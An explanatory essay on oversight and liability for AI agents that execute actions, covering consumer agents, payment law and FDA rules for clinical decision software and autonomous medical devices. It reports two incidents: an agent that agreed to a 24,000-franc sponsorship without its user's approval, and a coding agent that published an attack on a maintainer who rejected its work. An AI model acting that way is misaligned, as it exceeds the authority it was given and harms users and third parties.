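# How oversight and liability should change when AI moves from advising to executing

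## What changes when software acts instead of advising

Advisory software produces something for a person to use, such as a credit score, a suggested diagnosis, a draft letter or a list of trades to consider. Its output has no effect until someone decides to act on it. Execution means that the software itself takes an action that changes something outside it, such as placing a trade, sending a payment, renewing a prescription or deleting a file.

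An AI agent, in the engineering sense, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act using tools and accounts that someone has given it. In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for someone else, can bind them and owes them duties. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke, thinks an AI system lacks the capacity to be an agent in the legal sense, according to *when the machine decides liability*, an essay from the US advocacy group Better Markets.

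By late 2026, ordinary consumers could use AI agents that act for them. On December 2, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to people paying $20 a month, after previously requiring a $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). The brokerage Robinhood had begun offering trading agents to its roughly 29 million customers in September, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

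Dots AI agents still need a person's approval for each purchase they make through OpenAI's payment feature. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with something like a fingerprint. This is per-action approval, in which the system executes each action only after a person approves it. In a statement that Steele reproduced in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), OpenAI says it expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time. That would be a standing mandate, under which the user gives permission once and the system executes without asking again. The same agent could then do the same shopping under either arrangement, depending on the user's settings, which raises the question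 of whether oversight and liability should change with the setting.

### What the human decision does

When a person asks a chatbot to draft an email, the chain of causes is short. The person types a request, the model produces text, and the person chooses whether to send it. An agent asked to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the card details and finish the booking without anyone checking the steps in between. Both examples come from Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on how tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, could deal with agents.

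The most obvious benefit of having a person decide whether to send a draft is that they may catch a mistake, such as the wrong client's name. They may also miss it, because people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions (automation bias). Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. Without those things, approval is nominal review, in which the person does not or cannot assess what they approve.

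Waiting for a person's approval can mean missing opportunities, but it also limits harm. An agent that has to wait for its user to wake up may lose a cheap fare. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, asking users to review and consent to the terms before each purchase would reduce risk more effectively but make the product less attractive. A system that waits for approval gives people a chance to notice one mistake before it makes many more. When an agent acts in milliseconds, as Better Markets points out, a person would have to veto a decision faster than they could read it, so reviewing each action is no longer possible.

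Finally, a person who approved a loan refusal or a trade can be held responsible. They can explain the decision, and an injured party can sue them or their employer. The explanation may be poor and the lawsuit may fail, but the injured party knows whom to question or sue.

A case from early 2026, which Yao recounts from a *New York Times* report, shows what can happen without that decision. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. If the agent had only drafted its messages, he would have seen the figure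 before the businessman did. Instead, the deal was done by morning without anyone on his side seeing the figure, and the dispute was about who had agreed to what. This is a single incident, so it is not evidence of how often agents overstep.

When software acts, there are still people who may be responsible, including whoever built the agent, offered it to the public or switched it on. Artzt and deVadoss want the law to focus more on who delegated authority to the system and less on whether a human is nominally involved. I think that is a sensible place to start, but it does not settle the Davos case.

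Heyneman had asked the agent to get him into the event. Under Yao's analysis, a general request like that should not authorize a five-figure commitment, but the agent arrived at the sponsorship by pursuing exactly the goal he had set.

### Oversight and liability

Oversight covers what regulators and firms do to prevent harm: licensing, testing a system before release, supervising the people who use it, and monitoring it in use. Liability determines who compensates the people harmed when prevention fails.

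California has recent laws on both oversight and liability. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents. Under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape a claim simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. As Yao notes, neither law settles how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

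Private bodies also carry out oversight. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users order through AI agents to register with it, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. A company that does all this will probably avoid Visa's fines, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding the authority they gave it.

Negligence is one form of liability, and it covers carelessness. In UK law, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm and loss. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which can be harder to show when an agent is involved. A user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write some text and press send, but may be unable to foresee much of what happens when one prompt leads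 to hundreds of decisions.

Strict liability removes the need to prove that anyone was careless. Product liability, which is often strict, makes producers and sometimes sellers answer for harm from defective products. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, extends it to software. A producer is strictly liable even for defects that arise as the system learns after deployment, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But the directive leaves a large gap for financial agents because it doesn't cover pure economic loss, such as money lost through a payment error that causes no other harm, as Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (2026).

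A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in another person's interest, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary. Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrong. The standard case is an employer's liability for an employee, and the usual test is whether the employer controls how the work is done as well as its result. An AI agent cannot owe a duty to anyone, so a person or company has to owe any duty that a human employee would have owed.

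Such a dispute may involve five main parties. The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own business or service. OpenAI is both when it offers Dots to consumers. The user gives the instructions. A reviewing professional, such as a doctor or a financial adviser, may check the system's output before it reaches the patient or client. The injured third party may have had no dealings with the system. Yao gives the example of a software maintainer who rejected a coding agent's contribution in February 2026 and reported that the agent had then published a personalized attack on him. The agent's operator had reportedly not reviewed the post.

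### One agent in three settings

Suppose a household connects an AI agent to its checking account and its brokerage account. The instructions are to pay the bills, keep some cash in reserve and invest what is left. The agent can run in three settings:

- It only proposes. Each week it lists payments and trades, and a member of the household makes the ones they agree with.
- It executes with per-action approval. The same list appears with a button beside each item, and the agent carries out an item once someone presses the button.
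- It executes under a standing mandate. The household has allowed it to spend and invest up to $2,000 a month, and it does so without asking.

Now suppose the agent mistakes a fraudulent $900 invoice for a real one from the household's roofer. The model, the task and the error are the same in every setting. If the agent only proposes payments, a person types this one in. If each action needs approval, the person presses a button to approve it. Under the mandate, the agent pays it overnight without asking anyone, because the amount is well within the limit.

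The household's legal position against its bank may hardly change. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose to unauthorized electronic transfers from their accounts. A payment the household makes itself is not unauthorized, and neither is a transfer by someone the consumer has given the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission (the rule is reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*). The exclusion applies to a "person", which in the regulation means a human being or an organization, so it fits the company running the agent better than the agent itself. Goodwin nonetheless considers the matter largely settled, because a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, generally bears the consequences.

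For recurring bills, the regulation does distinguish between the settings. A "preauthorized" transfer is one that the consumer authorizes in advance, that recurs at substantially regular intervals, and that needs no further action from the consumer. According to the official commentary in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a payment is not preauthorized if the consumer must do something each month to start it, such as entering instructions on a home computer. A monthly electricity payment under the mandate would seem to qualify, but apparently not if the consumer had to press a button each month. The roofer's invoice is a one-off, so it falls outside the category in any setting, as would much of what a general-purpose agent does.

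The bigger change is in the household's position against the company that provides the agent. If the agent only proposed the payment, the complaint is about bad advice. If someone in the household approved the payment, the company can reply that they saw the payee and the amount. Under the mandate, the two sides have to argue about what the permission covered. Goodwin finds that US payment statutes leave this question open, so the answer depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make a connection. The user never ruled that out, but could still argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

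British payment law best fits systems in which a person approves each action. A payment counts as authorized if the payer consented in the form agreed with the payment provider, usually by entering a PIN or giving a fingerprint. According to Coyle, this ordinarily binds the consumer even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket. The rules are based on the assumption that a person exercises judgment when giving consent, but under a standing mandate no one may do so for the individual payment.

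An agent that only proposes investment trades looks like an adviser. One that trades under the mandate has something close to discretion, which in financial law is authority to choose a client's transactions without the client's consent to each one. An agent that needs approval for each trade is harder to classify. A household that studies every trade is making its own decisions, but one that approves forty trades in a minute may be leaving them to the agent, even though the software's settings are identical.

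### Why medicine and finance

Medicine and finance have both spent decades separating advice from action. US device law exempts some software partly because clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The difficult cases involve software that leaves the decision to a doctor who has little time or ability to check it. Financial law gives heavier duties to a manager with discretion than to an adviser whose client decides. Its difficult cases involve brokers whose clients formally approved trades that the broker really chose, which is known as control in fact. The medical test is therefore whether the person can evaluate the advice, while the financial test is who has the power to decide. An AI agent can pass one test and fail the other, as when a household understands every trade its agent makes but has no say in any of them before the money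 moves.

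## When clinical advice software escapes device regulation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device covers a lot of software. A company that makes a device must register it, follow manufacturing rules and often get the FDA's permission before selling it. Since the 1980s the agency has tried to exempt some software from these duties, partly on the reasoning that a competent person can intervene before the software affects the patient.

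*FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1987 draft policy that exempted several groups of computer products from registration and premarket notification. These included general-purpose products, teaching software, and products that "provide opportunity for competent human intervention". Makers of products that excluded such intervention had to notify the FDA before marketing them. Under this wording, a product qualified for the exemption if a competent person could intervene, whether or not anyone did. A second draft in 1989 repeated the exemption. The FDA (2019) later described that draft as a general statement of how it would decide whether a computer product was a device.

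Watson and colleagues say the 1989 draft guided the FDA for almost 20 years. But according to the FDA's summary (1996) of a public workshop in January 1996, the agency official Harvey Rudolph said it had no software policy, only a "draft" that had been around for several years. Rudolph thought that applying every device rule to all medical software would be a tremendous burden on the agency and on medicine. He suggested basing exemptions on risk, using criteria such as how serious the disease was, how soon the information would be used and how clear the algorithm was.

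Another official at the workshop, Mark Massi, described how the FDA reviewed software that interprets electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Reviewers would worry less about the algorithm's performance if the software used traditional measurements and a suitable physician read over the output. But the machines running this software went to clinicians of all kinds, so reviewers routinely asked for performance statistics even though a doctor might check the output.

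Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021) explains that the FDA abandoned its general policy before finishing it because software products had multiplied and become too varied and complex.

### The four criteria

In December 2016, Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to add section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, software that meets all four of its criteria is not a device. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the criteria, but it does not bind the courts or the public.

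To meet Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as ECG leads. The FDA reads this broadly. An ordinary photograph becomes a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, so it includes an ECG waveform, the readings of a continuous glucose monitor and a genetic sequence. Routine vital signs from separate appointments generally do not form a pattern.

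Criterion 2 also concerns the input. The software must display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical studies and guidelines. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while a stream of glucose readings is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. In its examples, it classifies five successive intervals between heartbeats from a wearable heart monitor as a pattern, but a report in which a clinician has diagnosed an irregular rhythm as medical information.

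Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA interprets this to mean that the software may influence the professional's judgment but may not replace or direct it. A list of treatment options, even a ranked one, meets the criterion, but a specific diagnosis or directive does not. Software that changed a drug dose by itself would also fail, because it would be carrying out a decision rather than recommending one.

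Criterion 4, the independent review test, requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient. It is the closest thing in the statute to the old idea of competent human intervention.

Congress also kept some software under regulation even if it meets all four criteria, including software that legally qualifies as class III, the highest-risk class of devices. The government can also end the exemption for a particular function, after notice and public comment, if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

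### What the reviewer has to be able to see

For independent review, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling provide:

- **Purpose:** what the product is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what medical information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- **Algorithm and validation:** a plain-language account of the general approach, such as expert opinion, statistical modeling or AI. The account should describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether they represent the clinician's own patients. It should also report the results of validation studies, including any groups in which the algorithm's performance is untested or highly variable.
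- **The individual patient:** the relevant facts about this patient, along with anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data.

Developers can take another approach if it achieves the same thing, but neither complexity nor trade secrecy excuses them from explaining the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the most useful information to come first. It says some developers may need to test whether users can understand what they see.

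Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the software discloses. In the exempt example, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, a note on the strength of each study, and the studies that best match the patient. The FDA treats the software in the other example as a device because it ranks approved depression treatments using the same kind of database but does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

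A third example is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer tells users that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It still counts as a device because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove the recommendation. The FDA does not suggest that the software is inaccurate. Because the test is whether users can see how a tool works, an accurate tool can be regulated as a device while a mediocre one escapes. Regulation does not ban the opaque tool, but it does require the FDA to examine evidence that the clinician is in no position to assess.

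Software for urgent decisions cannot escape device regulation by disclosing the basis for its advice. The FDA holds that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review that basis. It adds that time pressure increases automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. The agency's source for the effect of urgency is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, published by an aerospace institute, which is weak support for a rule about hospitals. But the rule does not depend much on automation bias, because a doctor with two minutes to decide cannot read a clinical study even if the software displays it conveniently.

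### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA has changed its position on how much advice software to exempt. A 2019 draft distinguished between software that "informs" a clinical decision and software that "drives" it, but the agency dropped this distinction in its final guidance of September 2022, as Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains. The law firm thought parts of the new interpretation were narrower than Congress intended. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* found that the final guidance does not exempt several types of software that the draft would have exempted.

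Much of the narrowing of the exemption came from criterion 3. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded from the exemption all software that supported time-critical decisions or gave a specific output. The second exclusion covered any risk score for a specific disease. The agency reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when the software gives a single answer than when it gives a list.

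Hospitals were already using such software. According to a news report excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, the health record companies Epic and Cerner had both built tools to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the FDA had cleared neither. The guidance now used a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, objected that Congress had not mentioned time-critical decisions in the law. In BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, he argued that additions like this hampered both developers and the physicians who use their products.

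The FDA issued new guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction, deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of criterion 3. The main changes since 2022 are these:

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
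| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Level of automation | Considered mainly under criterion 3 | Considered under criterion 4 |
| Explaining the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The change for single recommendations matters most in practice. It is a policy of enforcement discretion, so the software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to apply the rules. A developer relying on this policy has less legal certainty than one whose product Congress exempted, because the FDA could reverse it without new legislation.

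It is also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors may well disagree about whether that is the only suitable drug. Another example is a risk score, which is an estimate rather than an option. The FDA seems to be using the policy to let through more low-urgency tools than its wording suggests.

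The new guidance still describes automation bias but omits the 2022 claim that a single answer makes the bias more likely, and the FDA does not explain why. If that claim was right, the agency has relaxed its treatment of the outputs that clinicians are most likely to accept without thinking, so the experiments on automation bias are directly relevant to whether the change was wise.

Moving time pressure out of criterion 3 strengthens the FDA's legal argument more than it changes outcomes, because software must meet every criterion and urgent software still fails one. In 2022 the agency had to argue that urgent advice was not a recommendation, whereas now it can say that urgent advice is a recommendation nobody has time to review. Thompson is still right that the statute does not mention time, but it does require that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and review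 takes time.

The FDA has changed how it treats the level of automation in the same way. It used to ask mainly whether automation turned advice into direction, and now asks whether the professional can still review the basis for the advice. The guidance has no scale of automation and no example decided by automation alone, so developers can't tell how much automation is too much.

### Where the line falls

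Most of the FDA's new examples of enforcement discretion come with a variant that the agency would still regulate. For example, the FDA would not enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate software that uses the same information to predict the risk for the next 24 hours.

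Software can escape device regulation when it uses a patient's history and documented findings to assign a patient with chronic low back pain to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon. Software that does this for acute back pain after an injury remains regulated, because the patient may need immediate treatment. For lung transplants, the FDA would not enforce the rules against software that estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year to help with planning before surgery. It would enforce them against software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation or the hospital stay and to prompt an immediate response.

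In these examples, the exemption depends on how soon someone must act rather than how serious the illness is, so advice on end-stage kidney disease or chemotherapy can be exempt. Seriousness of disease, Rudolph's first criterion in 1996, is not part of the four criteria and now appears mainly in the exceptions for high-risk software.

The FDA's 2026 guidance does not define a time-critical decision, an omission that an article in the National Law Review had pointed out in the 2022 version. The 2026 examples leave a wide gap between 24 hours and 90 days, and some are hard to reconcile. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt, although the doctor presumably has to choose one that day. Software that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need to go to the hospital is a device because it supports time-critical decisions,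 although the example gives no time frame.

Two examples involving digoxin, a heart drug with dangerous side effects, are easier to reconcile. Exempt software can flag low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. Software that determines whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device. The doctor can delay the prescription to check the potassium result, but a poisoned patient may need treatment immediately.

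In other pairs, the regulatory treatment depends on the input. The policy covers software that drafts a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment from the diagnosis, age, other illnesses and the patient's preferences, for a professional to revise and finalize, but not if the software also analyzes brain scans. Similarly, software can be exempt if it lists approved treatments after a doctor enters the mutation found by an FDA-authorized lung cancer test, but it is a device if it lists them after reading a file of the patient's genetic variants, because the FDA treats the file as a pattern.

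### Advice to patients

Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device. The immediate reason is that the statute exempts only recommendations to a "health care professional". The FDA applies that term to anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or similar authority to provide health care, including nurses, pharmacists and social workers as well as doctors.

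The wording also fits the purpose of independent review. The FDA's examples of exempt software assume a user with the time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. A patient could receive every document the oncologist receives and still be unable to judge whether a study's comparison group was suitable. *Genetic database software as medical devices* (Thorogood, Touré and colleagues, 2018) describes the same tension in genetics, where software that explains findings could make them useful to ordinary people, but unreliable results are especially worrying when lay users can access them directly.

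The FDA gives the example of software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal, using the patient's blood sugar, food and planned exercise. This software is still regulated as a device, both because no professional sees the recommendation and because the patient has to act on it within minutes.

The FDA still doesn't review every health app. Under other policies, it declines to enforce the device rules against some patient software that it considers low-risk. Those policies depend on the software's risk, not on anyone's ability to check it. The rule also fits some cases poorly, since a patient who has managed diabetes for thirty years may understand an insulin recommendation better than a newly certified technologist does.

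### A test of the product, not the review

The independent review test depends on what the developer intended and disclosed, not on whether anyone actually reviews the software's advice. If every doctor in a hospital accepted the chemotherapy ranking without opening a study, the software would apparently remain exempt, even though review had become nominal. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* makes a related criticism of European device law, which also relies on intended purpose. In practice, whether software informs a decision or drives it depends on how clinicians behave, which a statement of purpose does not control.

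One practical defense of the FDA's approach is that a developer can control what its software displays but not whether a doctor reads it. If device status depended on whether doctors actually reviewed the output, the same program could be a device in one hospital and exempt in another, and the developer could not know which before selling it. Hospitals and professional bodies are better placed to supervise doctors.

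Developers also can't escape device regulation just by writing a careful label. As Thorogood and colleagues explain, the FDA also infers intended use from advertising, other statements, and the circumstances in which the maker knows people use the product. If a company labeled its software as decision support but advertised it as a way to stop reading charts, the agency could use the advertising as evidence against the company. Where the FDA expects usability testing, a developer has to find out whether real users can follow the explanation. This tests whether users can review the advice but doesn't measure how often they do.

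The rule on images has the opposite defect, because it can regulate software even when a professional can readily check its advice. In one FDA example, software that uses scans to create a radiation treatment plan is a device, even though a professional reviews the plan. In another, software ranks possible diagnoses for an abnormality in an image. A ranked list is normally acceptable, but this software doesn't qualify for the exemption because it uses an image as input. If a radiologist reads the image first and the software works only from the written findings, the same kind of advice can escape regulation.

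The FDA's explanation for regulating software that analyzes images and signals is mostly historical, since it has regulated such products for many years. A better reason is that a clinician can check a guideline against a potassium level more easily than work out what an algorithm detected in thousands of pixels. When the software starts from a radiologist's report, a trained person has already interpreted the image. This reason is persuasive for a family doctor who receives an analysis of a scan, but much less so for a radiologist, who can look at the scan and disagree. The type of input is therefore only a rough guide to whether someone can review the advice.

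### Language models and the meaning of "basis"

Suppose a language model reads a patient's record, recommends a blood pressure drug and explains why in a paragraph that cites a treatment guideline. The 2026 guidance names AI only in a list of approaches that a developer might summarize and does not discuss language models, so it leaves open whether the paragraph is the "basis" of the recommendation.

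On one reading, the model's written explanation does not show the basis for its recommendation, because the explanation is further output from the same model and may justify the recommendation plausibly without describing what produced it. In the mammogram example, the FDA objected that clinicians could not learn which variables had influenced the advice. If an explanation cited the patient's kidney function when something else in the record had determined the recommendation, the doctor would be misinformed about which variables influenced it.

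The other reading is that a doctor can check the advice without an accurate account of how the software produced it. If the guideline recommends the drug for patients like this one, the doctor can confirm that and decide independently. Human colleagues also give reasons that may not be what first persuaded them. The guidance gives this reading some support. It suggests showing how a patient's data match the criteria in a guideline, and it lets developers find other ways to enable review. Its looser wording on algorithms, which now calls for the "general approach", also supports this reading.

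The second reading is convincing when a recommendation follows closely from a source the doctor can open, but less so when the model has weighed dozens of facts in a long record. The doctor can check each fact the paragraph mentions, but would have to reread the record to find out what the paragraph left out. On either reading, the paragraph could not by itself meet the FDA's recommendations, which also call for a description of the underlying data and the results of validation studies, both of which the model's developer has to supply.

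General-purpose models raise a further difficulty because the FDA judges each function of a product separately. Mintz noted in 2021 that a single software suite could already have dozens of intended uses, some regulated and some not. A doctor could ask the same model about one patient's chronic back pain and another's injuries from a car crash. The developer can state that the model is only for non-urgent decisions, but doctors can still use it for urgent ones unless the software recognizes and declines those questions.

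## How device regulators treat software that diagnoses or treats by itself

Decision-support software is exempt from FDA review only if a clinician can check its advice. Otherwise, its maker has to persuade the FDA that it works. The FDA has authorized some software that makes a diagnosis or chooses a dose without a clinician's judgment, including a program that detects diabetic eye disease and another that controls insulin pumps.

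### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is the leading cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects the disease in photographs that primary care staff can take. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers' affiliations include IDx, the company that made IDx-DR.

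A staff member photographs each eye twice and sends the four images to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough. If they are, another algorithm combines signs of disease, such as tiny hemorrhages, into a single result. Retinal Physician reported that the doctor then receives one of two messages, either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months. If the images are too poor, the software gives no result, and the clinic should retest or refer the patient.

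The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The camera operators had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. During the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the retina. Expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results.

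The researchers could compare the two sets of results for 819 participants. The experts found more than mild retinopathy in 198 of them, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of those, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Because the company had deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, the researchers adjusted the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets the company had discussed with the FDA, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Sensitivity did so only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below the target.

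Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (about 1 in 23) had the disease, mostly in milder forms. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the center of the retina.

An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a tougher reference standard and partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff. In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but the FDA seems to have required higher sensitivity from the software than many doctors achieve.

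### The conditions attached to the diagnosis

US law puts devices in three classes, with class III the most heavily regulated. A new type of device starts in class III whatever its risk, but its maker can ask for a lower class through the De Novo process. The FDA put IDx-DR in class II, which means general rules plus "special controls" for that type of device should make it reasonably safe and effective.

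The special controls in eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), the online federal regulations, require the maker to test the software under the conditions in which clinics will use it and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The maker must also provide training, test whether it works, and define which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A large enough change requires a new submission to the FDA.

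The FDA authorized IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera, according to the decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The label must warn clinics not to use the product to look for other diseases. An eye doctor looking for retinopathy may notice other problems that the software may miss. In the trial, 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR, which was not designed to detect this, did not flag 6 of them.

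The FDA's view of the risks depended heavily on what people would do after the test. If the software wrongly flags a patient, an eye specialist will examine them before any treatment. If it misses the disease, the damage usually progresses slowly and the next screening may catch it. The FDA also noted that patients should keep seeing an eye specialist. That safeguard is weak because the product exists largely to reach people who don't see one.

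IDx-DR diagnoses without a doctor but does not act on its diagnosis. Someone still has to refer the patient, and under the label physicians should review the results. Having no doctor interpret the images matters most when the result is negative, because then nobody has a reason to look at the retina again for a year.

Digital Diagnostics makes the product, which is now called LumineticsCore. The company reports that over 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and accepts liability for the software by contract. The 2018 decision also made clearance easier for competitors, which can now show that their products are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. EyeArt obtained clearance in 2020 and AEYE-DS in November 2022, according to RegDataLab's *PIB*.

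Changes to the product still call for new evidence. In 2023 Digital Diagnostics tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye, at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that the FDA advised on the study's design. Some evidence also suggests that autonomous screening reaches more patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that in a randomized trial called ACCESS, autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

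### Insulin without asking

Automated insulin dosing is full execution, because the software changes how much of a drug enters someone's body. A sensor measures glucose and sends the reading to a control algorithm. The algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, calculates a small dose and commands a pump to deliver it. Later readings reflect the effect of that dose, and the algorithm uses them to adjust the next one.

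The algorithm in Insulet's Omnipod 5 system runs on the pump and can increase, decrease or pause insulin. The user chooses a glucose target between 100 and 150 mg/dL, according to the December 2025 clearance that Innolitics reproduces. The algorithm therefore has a standing mandate to act, but only for a very narrow purpose. The user can also switch to manual mode, in which the pump follows a schedule the user has set.

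The FDA put this type of controller in class II in December 2019, when it authorized Tandem's Control-IQ. The special controls in FDA's *Medical Devices; Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices* (2022) deal with problems that a purely advisory product would not have:

- The maker must show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns.
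- The controller must keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- It may take glucose readings only from monitors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative.
- It must store a record of its commands, the confirmations it receives, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so that others can audit them.
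- The controller's maker must have a plan for dividing complaints, investigations and reports of harm between itself and the companies that make the connected devices.

The regulation sets no maximum dose. It requires makers to show that they have controlled every hazard, and it repeatedly calls for measures that are "appropriate, as determined by FDA". In practice, therefore, much of the limit on the software comes from FDA's review of each product.

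Software that only recommends changes to a patient's insulin therapy is also in class II, according to Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, so the FDA's classification does not separate advice from execution. The special controls do more to separate them, since only a system that commands a pump needs a plan for losing contact with it.

Makers have gradually extended what these systems may do. FDA's *Product Classification* describes a narrower type of controller that can only suspend and resume insulin. Users of most systems are supposed to enter the carbohydrates in each meal, but iLet users only have to describe the meal as small, medium or large, according to the FDA. DBLG2, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, corrects for meals the user never enters, though PMLiVE notes that glucose control may be worse than if the user had entered them.

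Only some changes to an automated insulin system or its cleared uses need a clinical trial. Tandem's Control-IQ+ gained clearance for use in pregnancy in 2026 after a trial in pregnant women, according to Close Concerns' *Tandem’s Control-IQ+ becomes the first approved FDA-cleared AID system*. When Insulet lowered the Omnipod 5's minimum glucose target from 110 to 100 mg/dL, a simulated trial was enough. The same update also loosened the conditions for falling back on manual control by letting users acknowledge one of the system's alerts and stay in automated mode.

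### Europe's rules and the international grid

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers can certify most class I devices themselves, while independent organizations called notified bodies assess those in higher classes. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

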